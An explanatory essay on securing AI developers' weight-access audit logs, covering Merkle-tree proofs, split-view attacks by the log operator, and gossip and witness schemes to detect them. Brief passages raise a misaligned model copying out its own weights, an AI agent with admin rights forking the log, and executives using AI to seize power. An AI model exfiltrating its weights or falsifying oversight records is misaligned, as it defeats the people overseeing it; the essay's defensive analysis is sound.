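# Split-view attacks and witness cosigning for privately operated audit logs

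## What a weight-access log records and how its proofs work

An audit log records who did what in a computer system, and when. A tamper-evident log adds cryptographic fingerprints so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes to its entries. The best-known examples are the public logs of Certificate Transparency, which record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A company can also run such a log privately to record its own conduct, but then the company under scrutiny is also the one keeping the record. It could keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, which is called a split-view attack. One remedy is witness cosigning, in which outsiders sign a single version.

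A natural use for a log of this kind is to record access to an AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A *weight-access log* is the developer's record of which people and software read, copied, moved or changed its weights, and when. The software includes inference servers, training jobs and AI agents.

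Several groups would rely on such a log. Security staff use it to spot and investigate theft. A safety team may want to know whether an AI system inside the company has reached its own weights. Directors, auditors and regulators want evidence that management followed the access rules the board approved. Security staff may look at the log every hour, a director perhaps once a quarter, and a regulator perhaps only after an incident. People who check less often depend more on proof that nobody rewrote the log between checks.

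An entry in a weight-access log needs more than an account name and a time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that a record should let a reader reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it, with approvals and waivers logged beside the technical events. An entry for weights should therefore name the actor, the action, the version of the weights and the approval for the action.

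### Why developers concentrate and record access

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI specialists. It defines five security levels, from SL1 (enough to stop amateurs) to SL5 (plausibly enough to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states). At SL1, the developer logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it records every sensitive interaction in a "write-but-no-edit" system and polices copies of the weights across its network.

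SL3 is the first level to count insiders among the attackers, and its requirements are much heavier than those of lower levels. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff reach them only through interfaces that make copying hard. Each deliberate full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND also proposed that at most 100 people have output-limited access, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 have the power to make copies. At SL4, hardware prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs, for example by sending them to a separate network through a data diode, which carries data in only one direction.

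RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or infeasible. Centralising the copies of the weights was less controversial. One poorly guarded copy undermines both an otherwise sound system and its log, because the log covers only the copies whose access the developer routes through it.

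Later work has mostly built on this scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to research know-how and found it much harder to contain, because it sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are discrete files on servers, so an access log is a realistic control for them. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a RAND guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), lists a central inventory of production models, role-based access, and hash and signature checks on the weight files. The hash and signature checks protect the weights from alteration but don't protect the record of who opened them.

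*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for SL5, the top level. It requires isolated enclaves for any system with direct access to the weights, and two-person authorisation for weight operations. It also classes a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. The draft covers only measures with long lead times and leaves audit logging to existing government baselines. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. By August 2026, RAND had judged in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models, if they accepted limited connectivity and fixed software.

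*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven existing US compliance regimes to outline three possible ones for AI developers. The strictest relies on audits, in-person inspections, incident reports and quarterly risk reports.

An inspector in such a regime would presumably ask for the access log. A no-edit store or a data diode stops an employee from rewriting that log, but it doesn't stop the company, which owns the store, the diode and the software that displays the log to the inspector. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, makes the same point about Amazon's CloudTrail service, whose integrity checks depend on trust in Amazon as operator, which fails once the operator is a party to the dispute.

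In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach had already proposed that the logger prove its behaviour to auditors who do not trust it, instead of relying on write-only appliances, which are secure only if they operate correctly. The logger must prove that an entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

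Both proofs rely on a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A checker who holds a file's hash can therefore tell whether a file received later is the same or has been altered.

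A *digital signature* ties a message to a key. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. A signature can be valid even if the signed statement is false, but the signer can't deny having made the statement unless they can show that someone stole the key.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*. The operator computes each link from the previous link and the new entry:

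link(n) = H( link(n−1) ‖ entry(n) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". A change to entry 3 changes link 3 and every link after it, so a checker who kept a later link will notice. The trouble is cost. To confirm one old entry, a checker has to recompute the chain from that entry onwards. Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove one entry in a log of 80 million events. Their tree-based design needs about 3 KB for a log of that size, a figure that *Right to History* (2026), another proposal for logging AI agents, cites as evidence that the approach is practical.

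### A tree of eight access events

A *Merkle tree* gets its economy by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one *root hash* remains. The internet standard for certificate logs, the RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, fixes the rule exactly:

- hash of an entry = SHA-256( 0x00 ‖ entry )
- hash of a node = SHA-256( 0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child )

The differing first bytes stop anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below the total and the right branch holds the rest. The structure also works for entries that aren't certificates, and Google's *Transparent Logging* describes software that applies it to arbitrary data.

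SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so the example below uses a toy hash that combines two numbers by computing 3 × left + 7 × right and keeping the last two digits. Each entry's starting number is arbitrary.

| Entry | Event | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:55 inference server reads weights | 12 |
| 2 | 09:10 training job writes updated weights | 45 |
| 3 | 09:32 engineer A reads weights through a research tool | 83 |
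| 4 | 10:05 backup service copies weights | 27 |
| 5 | 11:20 engineer B copies weights to a new data centre | 64 |
| 6 | 13:45 inference server reads weights | 09 |
| 7 | 15:10 storage team moves weights | 40 |
| 8 | 16:30 AI agent opens weights for fine-tuning | 72 |

Entries 1 and 2 give 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so their parent is 51. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

```
                     88
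         19                      33
   51          38          55          24
12    45    83    27    64    09    40    72
#1    #2    #3    #4    #5    #6    #7    #8
```

The operator now signs a short statement that the log has eight entries and root hash 88. This is the *signed tree head*, or checkpoint. In the current format, set out in *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, it consists of the log's name, the number of entries, the root hash and the signature. The recommended signature scheme is ML-DSA-44, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

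Suppose an auditor holds that tree head and wants to confirm that the 11:20 copy is in the log. The operator supplies entry 5, its position, and an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: 09, 24 and 19. The auditor hashes the entry to get 64 and works upwards, using the position to decide which number goes on the left:

1. 3 × 64 + 7 × 09 = 255, giving 55
2. 3 × 55 + 7 × 24 = 333, giving 33
3. 3 × 19 + 7 × 33 = 288, giving 88

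The result matches the signed root, so entry 5 is in the log in exactly this form. If the operator had supplied an altered entry that recorded a read instead of a copy, its hash would be different. With a hash of 65 instead of 64, for example, the three steps give 58, 42 and 51, and the check fails. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

The auditor also kept a tree head from 14:00, when the log had six entries. Its root was 3 × 19 + 7 × 55 = 442, giving 42. A *consistency proof* links that tree head to the present one, again with three hashes: 19 (entries 1 to 4), 55 (entries 5 and 6) and 24 (entries 7 and 8). The auditor first combines 19 and 55 and gets 42, the old root. The auditor then combines 55 and 24 to get 33, and 19 and 33 to get 88, the new root. Both calculations use the same 19 and 55, so the first six entries are unchanged and the operator has only added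 entries after them.

If the operator had rewritten entry 5 at 15:00, changing its hash to 65, the node above entries 5 and 6 would be 58 and the later tree's root would be 51. A proof containing 58 would lead correctly to the new root. But it would make the old root 3 × 19 + 7 × 58 = 463, giving 63, while the auditor's saved tree head has 42. The operator could search for other numbers that fit when hashes have only two digits, but with SHA-256 it would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

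The proofs stay small because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. For a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it needs about 30 hashes. Consistency proofs are about as long. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, which is larger than either proof.

### Operator, checker, monitor and witness

The *log operator*, which for a weight-access log is the AI developer, adds entries, signs tree heads and produces proofs on request. A *checker* is anyone who relies on the log and verifies those proofs, such as a director, the safety team, an auditor or a regulator. Checking takes little work, but it is necessary. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes the routine, which is to verify inclusion for every record used, keep old tree heads, and check consistency proofs between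 them. A director who deletes last quarter's tree head can't check whether this quarter's is consistent with it.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the IETF's draft certificate standard, lets anyone who holds a log's signed promise to include an entry demand the inclusion proof later. Failure to produce the proof is evidence that the log has misbehaved. An executive who approved a copy of the weights could hold the same kind of signed promise.

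Neither proof shows the auditor whether engineer B should have copied the weights at 11:20. A *monitor* checks for that by reading the entries and looking for ones that should not be there. Security staff are the obvious monitors inside a company, and the same people may also be checkers. A *witness* is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log and signs a new one only if it extends the last. The operator cannot usefully act as a witness because it already signs the tree head.

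### What one checker can conclude

A checker who has verified inclusion and consistency proofs with the operator's genuine public key knows that a given entry is in the history it was shown, and that every tree head it has kept belongs to that one growing history. Consistency proofs rule out a fork only among the tree heads that one checker compares, so *Right to History* overstates their effect when it says they guarantee the log has not forked. An operator can still maintain a second tree, with its own valid signatures and proofs, and show it to someone else. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* forbids a log to sign inconsistent tree heads, but a checker who has seen only one history cannot tell whether the operator obeyed that rule.

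## How an operator shows different histories to different checkers

Suppose that nobody approved engineer B's copy of the weights at 11:20, and that management wants to keep it from the board. The security team already knows about the copy because its network alarms went off, so the version it reads has to contain the entry. The developer, as log operator, therefore keeps two trees. They share the first four entries. After that, the board's tree skips the copy and goes straight to the 13:45 read:

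```
                     32
         19                      25
   51          38          07          |
12    45    83    27    09    40       72
#1    #2    #3    #4    #5    #6       #7
```

The seventh entry has no partner, so its hash moves up a level unchanged. On the right-hand side, 3 × 09 + 7 × 40 = 307 gives 07, and 3 × 07 + 7 × 72 = 525 gives 25. For the root, 3 × 19 + 7 × 25 = 232 gives 32. The operator uses the same key to sign "seven entries, root 32" for the board and "eight entries, root 88" for the security team.

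Both sides then run every check they have:

| Check | Security team | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Latest tree head | 8 entries, root 88, valid signature | 7 entries, root 32, valid signature |
| Inclusion of the 15:10 move | 72, 55, 19 lead to 88 | 09, 72, 19 lead to 32 |
| Consistency with the 10:30 tree head (4 entries, root 19) | 33 links 19 to 88 | 25 links 19 to 32 |
| Consistency with the 14:00 tree head | 19, 55, 24 link root 42 (6 entries) to 88 | 19, 09, 40, 72 link root 20 (5 entries) to 32 |

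A director who asks about the 15:10 move computes 07, 25 and 32, and the result matches the signed root. The security team asks about the same event, receives different hashes and correctly computes 88. A director who downloads all seven entries and rebuilds the whole tree also gets 32. Only a request for an inclusion proof of the 11:20 copy would expose the operator, and a director would have to know about the copy to make that request.

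The fork shows only when someone compares the two tree heads. The operator could produce a valid consistency proof only if the board's seven entries were the first seven of the security team's eight. For the security team's first seven entries, 3 × 55 + 7 × 40 = 445 gives 45, and 3 × 19 + 7 × 45 = 372 gives a root of 72. The board holds a root of 32, so no valid consistency proof exists.

Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues point out in *Consistency-or-Die* that logs of messaging users' encryption keys are also open to split-view attacks. *RFC 9162*, the certificate-log standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, acknowledges that certificate logs are too and concludes that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

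### Fork consistency

Computer scientists worked on this problem before certificate logs existed. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) describes *fork consistency*, a property that users can enforce against a file server they don't trust. If the server hides even one change by one user from another, those two users will never see each other's changes again.

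*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* describes a file system that put this into practice, and explains it through a deliberately inefficient version. The server stores a list of every operation, and each user signs each new operation together with the entire history before it. Before signing, the user's software checks that its own previous operation is still in the list. If the server hides user A's change to a file from user B, A has signed a history that contains the change and B signs one that lacks it, so neither history is the beginning of the other. From then on, each user's software accepts only extensions of the history that user signed.

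Li and colleagues call this the strongest integrity possible without a trusted party online. If A edits a file and disconnects, and B arrives later with no reason to expect an edit, B can't tell if the server has discarded it. To limit the damage, they suggest having a trusted box write to one file every five seconds. Anyone who sees its latest update knows the server can have separated them from the other readers for at most five seconds.

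A weight-access log protects its checkers less than SUNDR protects its users, because most checkers only read it. In SUNDR, a single later operation by user A exposes the fork if it reaches user B, since A's signature covers the history that A saw. Directors don't normally add entries, so the security team's tree contains no record of what the board has seen.

The operator still has to keep the two groups apart permanently. transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* describes a split view as easy to present but hard to maintain, because one lapse exposes it. The operator has to send every later tree head and proof to the right group. Entry numbers can also expose the split, since the 15:10 move is entry 7 for the security team and entry 6 for the board. Adding the missing copy to the board's tree the next day wouldn't help, because the entries would be in a different order and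 the old tree heads would still conflict.

The operator can return the readers to a single history only if one of them accepts a new tree head without checking it against the last. A reader could skip that check innocently. McMillion (2026) warns in *Key Transparency Architecture*, a draft standard for logs of encryption keys, that users can lose their saved state and that an attacker might cause the loss. The operator would have the same opportunity with a director who has replaced a laptop, or with a new director who has never held a tree head.

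### Hash chains, hardware keys and write-once storage

A hash chain doesn't prevent this, because the operator can build one chain with the copy and another without it, and both will verify. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) presents a hash-chained log for AI workflows and acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could change an entry and recompute the whole chain. The software caught all 2,000 random alterations in Nakrani's tests, but the tests altered finished chains without recomputing them. Recomputing is quick, since recording 100,000 events takes about four seconds on one processor core by Nakrani's timings. The remedy is to anchor the latest link in a record outside the log, which Nakrani leaves to future work.

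A hardware security module holds a signing key and signs on request without revealing it, so a thief can't extract the key. But the operator's software decides what to submit, and an ordinary module will sign both root 88 and root 32. Engineers could program the module to refuse any tree head that doesn't extend the last one it signed. The module would then do a witness's job, but under the company's control, and the company might still be able to reset its memory or load the same key into a second module.

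An operator using write-once storage can fill a second store with a different history, and a reader can't tell how many stores exist. WhatsApp, which runs a log of its users' encryption keys, relies on an Amazon storage bucket with a five-year retention period to keep everyone on the same version. Brorsson and colleagues object that consistency then depends on a single third party. A developer that kept its weight-access log on its own hardware would not have even that third party.

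### Why a private log is easier to split

Independent observers monitor public logs and keep records of what they see. In November 2020, *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported that a certificate log had signed tree heads (STHs) for 228,935 and 455,962 entries but could not produce a valid consistency proof between them. Another observer, Kurt Roeckx, searched a private collection of tree heads and found that the log had signed a good one and the bad one within a second of each other. TrustAsia had cloned its live system for stress tests, and a misconfigured test machine diverted some live data into the test database. Chrome retired the log even though the inconsistency was accidental.

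A weight-access log has perhaps a few dozen readers, and the operator knows who they all are. They log in, so the server can identify whether a request comes from a director or a security engineer. To show them different histories, the operator needs little more than a rule that assigns each account to a tree. The readers also have few occasions to compare the histories they were shown, since the log is confidential and directors seldom look at it.

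McMillion describes a test that works only if the operator can't tell who is asking. A user fetches the tree head once while logged in and once over an anonymous channel, and compares the two. An operator that keeps different versions has to guess which one to send over the anonymous channel. If it guesses at random between two versions, the chance that ten anonymous requests all match the logged-in one is about one in a thousand. A developer could offer such a channel for tree heads alone, since they contain no entries. With so few readers, though, the operator might well guess who was asking from the timing.

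### Rollback, freezing, backdating and omission

An operator can mislead checkers in other ways, and a consistency check catches few of them.

| What the operator does | Does one checker's consistency check catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Split view: shows different histories to different checkers | No | Comparison with a checker on the other side |
| Rollback: returns to an earlier state and drops later entries | Yes, if the checker kept a tree head that covers the dropped entries | Comparison with a checker who kept one |
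| Frozen view: keeps serving an old tree head | No | A limit on the age of tree heads |
| Backdating: adds an entry late with an earlier time in it | No | Tree heads saved on known dates |
| Omission: never logs the event | No | Evidence from outside the log |

A log that has been rolled back can fork as soon as it starts growing again. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon outage stopped backups of a certificate log run by the security company Venafi, but the log kept growing. That evening the server restored an old backup and signed a tree head for 90,161 entries, although it had already signed one for 90,167. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, found two different certificates recorded at the same position, whereas a clean rollback would have reproduced the beginning of the earlier history. Venafi stopped the server after about two minutes, by which time nine monitors had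 received the bad tree head.

Ben Laurie, a co-author of the certificate-log standard, inferred that the log had ended up with all the same certificates in a different order. He argued that if Venafi could demonstrate this, it had met the intent of the system and should keep its approval. Ayer replied that a log can't take back a signed tree head, and that every program that encountered this one would raise an alarm. I see no answer to Ayer's point for a weight-access log, where it matters whether an access came before or after its approval.

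A frozen view is harder to prove because it creates no contradiction. The operator could show the board the 10:30 tree head, with four entries and root 19, throughout an afternoon meeting. The next day it could supply all eight entries with a valid consistency proof. McMillion proposes that the application limit how stale an answer may be. Checkers then need a trustworthy date for each tree head, but the basic fields of the current checkpoint format don't include one.

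A backdated entry also passes the consistency check. Suppose management adds a ninth entry the next morning, recording that an executive approved the 11:20 copy at 11:05. The new tree extends the old one. But the security team has a tree head from 14:00 with six entries, so any entry numbered seven or higher must have been added after 14:00. The checker has to read the entry to notice the gap between the claimed approval time and the time it was logged, since the proof covers only the entry's position and content.

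Comparing histories cannot reveal an event that the operator leaves out for everyone, because all the checkers see the same incomplete history. Nakrani assumes that the software records events honestly. Anyone who controls that software would find it easier to leave the copy out of the log for everyone than to maintain two trees, and would avoid signing two contradictory tree heads. A split view is worth the trouble only when some reader would notice the missing entry, as the security team would here. Protection against split views is therefore most valuable where the developer has also made it hard to reach the weights without creating an entry.

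### Who might do it

The most obvious attacker is an insider with administrator rights over the log server. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, the slides for a talk on SUNDR by Mazières, Li and Shasha, lists system administrators, contractors and hosting staff among the people who can reach data they don't need. Engineer B might have such rights, and so might an AI agent that maintains the company's servers. A lone insider would have to fool colleagues who work on the same machines, so the fork would probably have to be brief or affect only a reader who rarely checks the log.

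An intruder who steals the log's key can sign a second history, but to deliver it, the intruder must also control the log server or the connection to a particular checker. Intruders do gain such control. Li and colleagues cite the 2003 attack on Debian, a free operating system, in which someone used a stolen password and a software flaw to take over the project's main source-code server. Staff froze development for several days while they looked for damage.

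In *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda describes transparency as ultimately a matter of staking one's reputation. A company that signs two histories risks its reputation if it is caught later. That risk may not deter an intruder who signs them with a stolen key, because the reputation at stake is still the company's.

Senior executives are the hardest insiders to guard against, because they can order staff to run both versions of the log and decide who sees which. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, names them as the most significant security threat inside AI projects. They may have, or demand, permission to use models without guardrails or to build in secret loyalties to one person or group. Forethought concludes that security measures must withstand even the most senior insiders.

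Today, executives who wanted to show different checkers different histories of a log would need help from engineers, any of whom might disclose it. Forethought expects that obstacle to weaken as AI systems replace staff, since a chief executive could then direct the work without any other human knowing. It proposes hashing an AI model's weights immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places, so that people can later check for tampering. Copies of a log's tree heads would also need to be stored in several safe places, at least some of them beyond the executives' reach. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that the leader could not remove others alone, such as government oversight.

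## Comparing tree heads among checkers: gossip protocols

The board and the security team could expose the fork by showing each other their tree heads. Engineers call this kind of exchange *gossip*. Each checker sends the other its latest signed tree head and verifies the signature on the one it receives. If both tree heads cover the same number of entries, their roots must be identical. If the sizes differ, the checkers ask the operator for a consistency proof from the smaller tree to the larger.

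Two valid tree heads with the same size and different roots prove misconduct. Anyone with the operator's public key can verify this proof without trusting the checkers or seeing any entries. The proof shows that the operator's key signed two histories, but not why. TrustAsia's conflicting tree heads, for example, came from a misconfigured test machine.

Tree heads of different sizes give weaker evidence. The operator can't produce a valid consistency proof between the board's seven-entry tree head and the security team's eight-entry one, but it can send an invalid proof or say that the server is down. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) treats this case only as a warning, which other participants should confirm by asking the log themselves.

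Because the security team has all eight entries, it can do better by proving the fork to an outsider, still without revealing an entry. The proof consists of the two signed tree heads and the hashes 19, 55, 40 and 72. Those four hashes show that the first seven entries behind root 88 have a root of 72, and with SHA-256, no other seven-entry root would fit. The board's tree head gives 32 for seven entries instead.

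### Gossip through websites and routers

Chuat and colleagues designed their protocols for web browsers, which don't communicate directly with one another, so websites pass tree heads between them. A browser attaches its tree head to an ordinary encrypted request, and the site compares it with its own tree head and sends its own back. After verifying that the larger tree head extends the smaller, each side keeps only the larger, since it can reveal any fork that the smaller could.

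In the first version of the protocol, browsers and sites ask the log for a consistency proof whenever the tree sizes differ. In the second, they pass the proof along with the two tree heads it connects. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of users taking part. The extra queries to the log equalled 8.58% of the participants' secure connections in the first version and 0.0058% in the second. About 70% of participants in the second version held a tree head from the past 24 hours. These figures measure how tree heads spread and how many extra queries that takes, but the simulation didn't include any attacks.

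*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) describes a gossip protocol meant to require no work from browsers or websites. Routers and switches copy any tree heads that pass through them unencrypted. A separate computer, called a challenger, later asks the log to prove that those tree heads are consistent with ones it fetched itself. This works only if the log's operator can't tell challengers apart, because otherwise it could show each challenger the same history it showed the users whose tree heads that challenger is checking. The paper suggests that challengers connect through an anonymity network such as Tor.

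Measurements taken over 20 days in about 3,500 networks suggest that if the 32 top-ranked networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of the measured address space for a log hosted by Google and 58.1% for one hosted by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Google's figure is lower because its servers are closer to users, so traffic crosses fewer networks. A user whose whole connection is controlled by the attacker gets no protection.

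The design would not suit a weight-access log. Many of the log's tree heads would travel over the developer's own network, and with so few readers, challengers would again be easy to identify.

### When the operator carries the messages

Gossip is harder for users of messaging services, because they normally reach each other through the company they are checking. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes one of the few deployed gossip systems. Phones put hashes from Apple's log of encryption keys into the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, and the receiving phones check them for consistency. Apple says only third-party auditors can detect some remaining problems. Brorsson and colleagues consider the protection weak, because the phones have no proper channel outside the service.

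Their own design, Consistency-or-Die, accepts that every message passes through the operator. It works in rounds:

1. The operator sends every user a signed view of the log.
2. Each user's phone runs a private lottery, using its own secret key and a random number that all users share.
3. The winners sign the view they received and attach a proof that they won. The operator learns who they are only after it has committed itself to what it sent them.
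4. Every user downloads the winners' signatures. If too few winners signed, or if any of them signed a different view, the phone stops taking part for good.

The security model assumes that the attacker controls fewer than one third of active users. Checking 1,000 winners takes about two seconds on an iPhone 12. Pagnin's *Split-View protection in centralised transparency logs* suggests that the method may also be relevant to other centralised services.

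A weight-access log has too few checkers for Consistency-or-Die's lottery, which protects the winners by hiding them in a crowd. An operator with ten checkers could put pressure on all of them. Fake users are another danger. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) object in *Fortress* that Consistency-or-Die needs a trusted outside party to vouch for users' identities. A developer that issued its checkers' accounts itself could invent as many checkers as it needed.

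Fortress relies on people's existing contacts. In every round, each user signs the log summary they received, and the server forwards the signed summary to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. The server can't forge those signatures as long as everyone has the right keys. But when a user loses her phone and needs a new key, a server that distributes the key can substitute one of its own and sign false messages in her name. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that no protocol can avoid this without at least one contact outside the service for each lost key.

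In Fortress, Alice would meet one contact in person, for example to scan a code. Her other contacts accept the new key only after a majority of her contacts have confirmed it through the ordinary service. Users also contact each other outside the service if a message is missing or a signature is bad. Either all honest users then accept the same data, or at least one of them obtains a publicly verifiable proof of misconduct. Dishonest users can't fabricate such a proof against an honest server.

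This is a mathematical result, and Kucherenko and colleagues say the protocol is not ready to deploy. They assume that everyone is online in every round, that contacts never change, and that the attacker compromises at most one user in any neighbourhood of contacts. Their point about lost keys still applies directly to a weight-access log. A director with a new laptop should get the last tree head and the other checkers' keys from a fellow checker, not the developer.

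### Why browsers check logs in other ways

Gossip has had little use in the setting it was first proposed for. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier finding of "next to no deployment in the wild". They thought the likely reasons were that existing proposals needed major changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or blockchains. Their proposal replaces gossip among users with a set of witnesses who each sign tree heads independently.

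Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) adds that browsers have no obvious way to find and talk to each other. The internet's standards body tried to specify gossip. Its draft, *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), described three mechanisms: browsers could return logs' signed promises to the websites concerned, spread tree heads through websites, or report to a trusted auditor. The draft expired in July 2018, and according to Educated Guesswork, no browser is known to have implemented gossip.

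Privacy was also an obstacle. A tree head that everyone shares reveals nothing about its holder, but to catch a log that has left out a certificate, a browser has to ask about that certificate, which reveals the site the user visited.

It was also unclear who would act on an alarm. Chuat and colleagues assumed that a monitor would receive the reports. Any alarm would come late. In *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems*, Fasllija classes gossip as reactive because users compare tree heads after accepting a proof. By then, an attacker with a false certificate may already have read the user's traffic.

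Browsers now rely mostly on signed promises from several logs. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found that no major browser checks for itself that a certificate is in a log. Chrome, Firefox and Safari instead require promises from two or three logs, depending on how long the certificate is valid. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, says that Firefox simply verifies these promises as countersignatures and leaves private auditing to future work.

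Chrome also checks a sample of the promises against Google's own records. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) proposed extending these checks from users with enhanced protection to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's warning service for dangerous sites. By default, Chrome looks up a small share of promises while partly hiding which ones. It uploads the details only if the certificate should be in Google's records but isn't. *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (DeBlasio, 2023) confirmed that Chrome does no auditing for users who switch off Safe Browsing.

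Google separately monitors the logs for consistency. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. Gossip among browsers never had anyone responsible for handling incidents.

Treitz concludes from a formal analysis that this kind of auditing can remove the need to assume an honest log, while gossip cannot. Educated Guesswork objects that users then depend on Google to guarantee that logs have published the certificates. Browser users can perhaps accept this, since they already trust the browser's maker to update their software. For a weight-access log, the equivalent central party would be the developer itself.

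### A routine for five to ten checkers

Most of the obstacles to gossip on the web disappear in a small group of checkers. They can learn who the others are, share tree heads without revealing any entries, and appoint someone to act on an alarm. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with AI models, already uses gossip among a single user's devices. The devices pause new conversations, exchange their latest signed states over an encrypted channel and compare the roots. A developer can't pause all access to its weights every week, but it can sign a dated tree head at a fixed time for all the checkers to compare.

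Suppose a log has ten checkers: four directors, three security engineers, two external auditors and a regulator. A workable routine would be:

1. **Set-up.** The checkers meet once in person. They record the developer's public key, each other's contact details, and a signing key for each checker. If the developer has given different people different public keys, they find out here.
2. **Daily reference.** The developer signs exactly one official tree head for each midnight, with the date under the signature. It may sign others in between.
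3. **Weekly exchange.** Every Monday, each checker fetches the latest official tree head through their own account, verifies that it extends the last one they saved, signs it and posts it to the whole group. They use a channel that the developer doesn't run, such as a Signal group or the audit firm's file-sharing site.
4. **Comparison.** Each checker's software compares all ten posts and saves them. If two differ, the checkers keep both and alert a person they have named in advance.
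5. **Roll call.** One of the auditors notes who has posted and contacts anyone missing by Wednesday.

Dated tree heads largely solve the problem of unequal sizes. If the developer has committed to signing only one tree head for each midnight, two different tree heads with the same date prove misconduct, whatever their sizes. The exchange also exposes a frozen view, because a director still receiving last week's tree head will see that everyone else has a newer one.

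The consistency check in the third step is essential because without it, the operator could show a director the true history every Monday and the false one for the rest of the week. A director could also miss a false history by fetching a fresh tree head for the exchange after relying on a different one at a board meeting. Directors should save every tree head they rely on and check it against the next official one.

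Checkers exchange little data when they compare tree heads. A tree head with its ML-DSA-44 signature takes up about 2.5 KB, and a checker's own signature of the same type adds about another 2.5 KB, so ten posts a week total roughly 50 KB. Software can do nearly all of the work.

Every checker should post its tree head to all the others. Suppose ten directors check the log, and the operator shows one of them a different tree. If, to save effort, only one random pair compares tree heads each week, the fork would go undetected for five weeks on average, because only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the deceived director. It would have about a one-in-nine chance of going undetected for ten weeks. If all ten directors post their tree heads, the first exchange exposes the fork.

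Checkers who compare roots by telephone should read out all 64 characters. The developer writes both histories, so it could vary minor details in each until the roots began with the same characters. Matching the first 16 would take only about four billion attempts, which is little work for a company with its own data centres.

### Where the routine can fail

The simplest failure is that people stop posting. An operator would target whoever posts least. If a director posts one week in four, a fork shown only to that director would go undetected for about four weeks on average. If the director posts once a quarter, it could go undetected for three months. The auditor should treat a missing post as an open problem, and automatic posting would help prevent missed posts.

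Company email is a poor channel because the developer's administrators can delay, delete or alter messages. The developer holds the log's signing key, so it could intercept the board's message and swap the tree head with root 32 for the one with root 88. The substituted tree head's signature would be valid, and the security team would see a match. The checkers can prevent this by signing their messages, provided that they exchanged keys in person and keep the private keys off the developer's machines. An outside messaging service gives little protection on a laptop that the developer manages, since the developer could change what the software posts or displays.

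Some checkers may not be free to talk to the others. Security engineers have confidentiality agreements, regulators have secrecy rules, and management could insist that all contact with the board go through the legal department. If the four directors then compared tree heads only among themselves, all four would have root 32 and find nothing wrong. The log's access agreement should therefore explicitly allow every checker to share tree heads with the others and to show conflicting ones to an outsider. The developer might object that tree heads reveal how many entries the log has, and so how often people and software use the weights.

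Even with that right, employees still take orders from management. An executive could tell the security engineers to post the board's tree head instead of their own, and all ten posts would match. An auditor could make this riskier by visiting the security team unannounced and comparing the tree head on its working screens with the one the team had posted.

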